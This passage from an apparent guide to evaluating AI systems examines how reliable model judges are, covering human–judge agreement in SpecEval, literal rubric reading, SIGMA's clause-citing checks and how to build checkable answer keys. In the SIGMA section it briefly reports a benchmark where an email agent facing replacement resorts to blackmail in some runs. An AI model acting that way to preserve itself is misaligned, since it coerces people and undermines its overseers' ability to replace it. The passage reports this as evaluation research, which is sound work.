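Many of the tests in earlier sections rely on a model judge, and the usual way to check one is to compare its verdicts with people's. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used three model judges to assess whether 16 models followed behaviour guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To check the judges, three people labelled 60 responses for compliance with OpenAI's guidelines.

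The three human raters agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.23 for one pair and about 0 for the other two. Between human raters and model judges, it ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. Ahmed and colleagues note that each rater agreed with the judges, on average, at least as well as with the other raters. They say the values are low because most responses complied.

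That explanation is arithmetically sound, but it does not rescue the check. Suppose two raters each find 6 breaches in 60 responses and only one response is on both lists. They agree on 50 of the 60 responses, or 83%. Chance alone would produce 82%, so

kappa = (0.833 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.07.

The raters' high raw agreement comes from the easy, compliant responses. Of the 11 responses that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only one. A test of fit depends on those cases, so agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is a very low standard for a judge. A tester would learn more from a sample with about as many breaches as compliant responses.

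Scores for the same model on the same guidelines could differ by more than 9 percentage points depending on the judge. Of the three judges, GPT-4.1 was the strictest and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most lenient. Both slightly favoured their own responses under their own company's guidelines.

Even when the judges agree, it can be unclear what their verdict means. Under one of OpenAI's guidelines, a refusal should typically be a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. Three models were asked to write a fake recruiter's message that would trick a named person into entering personal details. GPT-4.1 refused in one sentence, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused and explained why the request was wrong. All three judges gave the longer refusals a failing verdict. Ahmed and colleagues consider this guideline straightforward to evaluate, and the verdicts follow its wording.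 But the guideline sets OpenAI's house style, which does not bind Anthropic or Google. At the refund desk, this would be like marking the Leeds branch down for ignoring a Dublin policy. The study's main comparison avoids the problem by judging each company's models against that company's own guidelines.

### Judges that follow the rubric too literally

Under another OpenAI guideline, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, a user's friend is unconscious beside a pool, nobody knows how to resuscitate him, and an ambulance is on its way. Three models gave step-by-step instructions, and all the judges failed them for being too detailed. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the guideline's wording at the expense of its purpose, and that the wording is partly to blame. A tester who reads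 the guideline strictly could defend the verdict, just as they could defend refusing a refund on day 31.

Literal judging can also let failures through. If a rubric tells a judge to look for false claims about a subject, a response about something else can pass because it makes no claims about that subject. In one such case, a model judge wrote that the response had failed to address the question, and then passed it. Similarly, if Samir asks whether he can return a clearance kettle and the agent describes the shop's delivery charges, a judge looking for false claims about refunds would find none.

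A literal judge undercounts failures when the rubric omits something that matters and overcounts them when the wording is stricter than the purpose. Adding "the reply must answer the customer's question" to the rubric fixes the delivery example, but other gaps may remain. Reading the judge's explanations helps to find them, because a judge may describe a failure accurately but not count it in the verdict.

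### Making the judge name the clause

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own training tasks about ethical dilemmas, along with the criteria for marking them. The tasks are paired cases. In one pair, a project leader allows an assistant to keep some old data for later use in one case, and approves only a single analysis in the other.

Before a pair enters the training set, the same model checks it against a numbered list of written principles. To report a breach, the model must cite the number of the principle, and it is instructed to report no breach if it can't. Before objecting to a marking criterion, it must also quote the criterion and state what a response would have to do to pass, which guards against mistaking a requirement for its opposite.

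When a judge names the clause it relied on, a person can check it. If a judge fails the agent for refusing Owen and cites the 30-day limit, anyone can see that Owen came on day 12 and that the judge cited the wrong clause. But a correct citation does not make the verdict correct. The judges in the resuscitation case, for example, had the right guideline in front of them. The rule for doubtful cases also requires a judge to find no breach unless it can cite one, so the judge will miss breaches that are hard to locate.

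During training, a grader in Zhang and colleagues' system reads one section of the principles at a time and first decides whether it applies to the response. The score leaves out sections the grader considers irrelevant. The grader is therefore judging fit itself, and if it wrongly dismisses a section, a breach of that section isn't counted, much as ConditionalQA's average left out unanswered questions.

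The system has the same circularity as the debt-collection study, because one model writes the tasks and criteria and assigns the marks. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring the results on separate benchmarks. In one, an email agent that is about to be replaced can use blackmail and other harmful acts. The trained model did so in 9.0% of runs, compared with 20.3% when the researchers skipped the checking and revision of tasks. This supports the checking as a whole, but it does not show how much naming the clause contributed, since the same checks also rejected tasks that were too easy or had inconsistent criteria.

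### Building a key that others can check

The first safeguard is independent labelling. At least two people who know the policy should decide which guidance applies to each case. They should work only from the information the system will receive, without seeing its answer or each other's. A second language model is a weaker substitute. Xiao and Cai had three models read 24 ConditionalQA cases without the reference answers and used their disagreements to find points to review, but did not treat their agreement as proof.

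The labellers also need an "undetermined" option, with a note of what is missing. For Samir, they would note that the answer depends on where the kettle came from. The test can then give credit for looking that up instead of rewarding a lucky guess. For a condition such as "unused", they might note that the policy allows either reading, and the grader could accept both.

Where labellers disagree, the tester should publish their separate labels and report scores with and without the disputed cases. Settling the disputes privately hides how much a model's score depends on those decisions. If a model does the grading, the tester should also report how closely it agrees with people, for example by stating how many of the breaches flagged by people the model also found.

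Before testing any model, the tester can try the grader on responses whose correct marks are known. LegalBench's own reference answers scored only 92 out of 96 when run through its scorer, which reveals the problem with zeros. Writing the same amounts with pence or cents would have revealed the problem with decimals. For the refund desk, useful trials include a correct refusal in unusual words, a reply with the right price but the wrong verdict, a polite reply with no verdict, and no reply.

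Faults will still turn up after publication, so the tester should keep every response. Xiao and Cai distinguish corrections that let the tester re-mark old responses from changes that require new responses. The table applies their distinction to the refund desk.

| What the tester changes | What to do with the old responses |
|---|---|
| The key wrongly said that Petra was due a refund | Mark them again |
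| The grader read £29.99 as £2,999 | Mark them again |
| The prompt had left out the clearance exception | Run the system again with the full policy |
| The policy now says how to count the 30 days | Run the system again, and treat it as a new test |
| The right answer for a case is still unclear | Set the case aside and report how many such cases there are |

Marking the same responses before and after correcting the answer key or grader shows exactly how much the correction changed the score. If the tester also ran the models again, part of the difference could come from the new responses. Scores from before and after a change to the prompt or the policy can't be compared this way, because the system has answered a different question.
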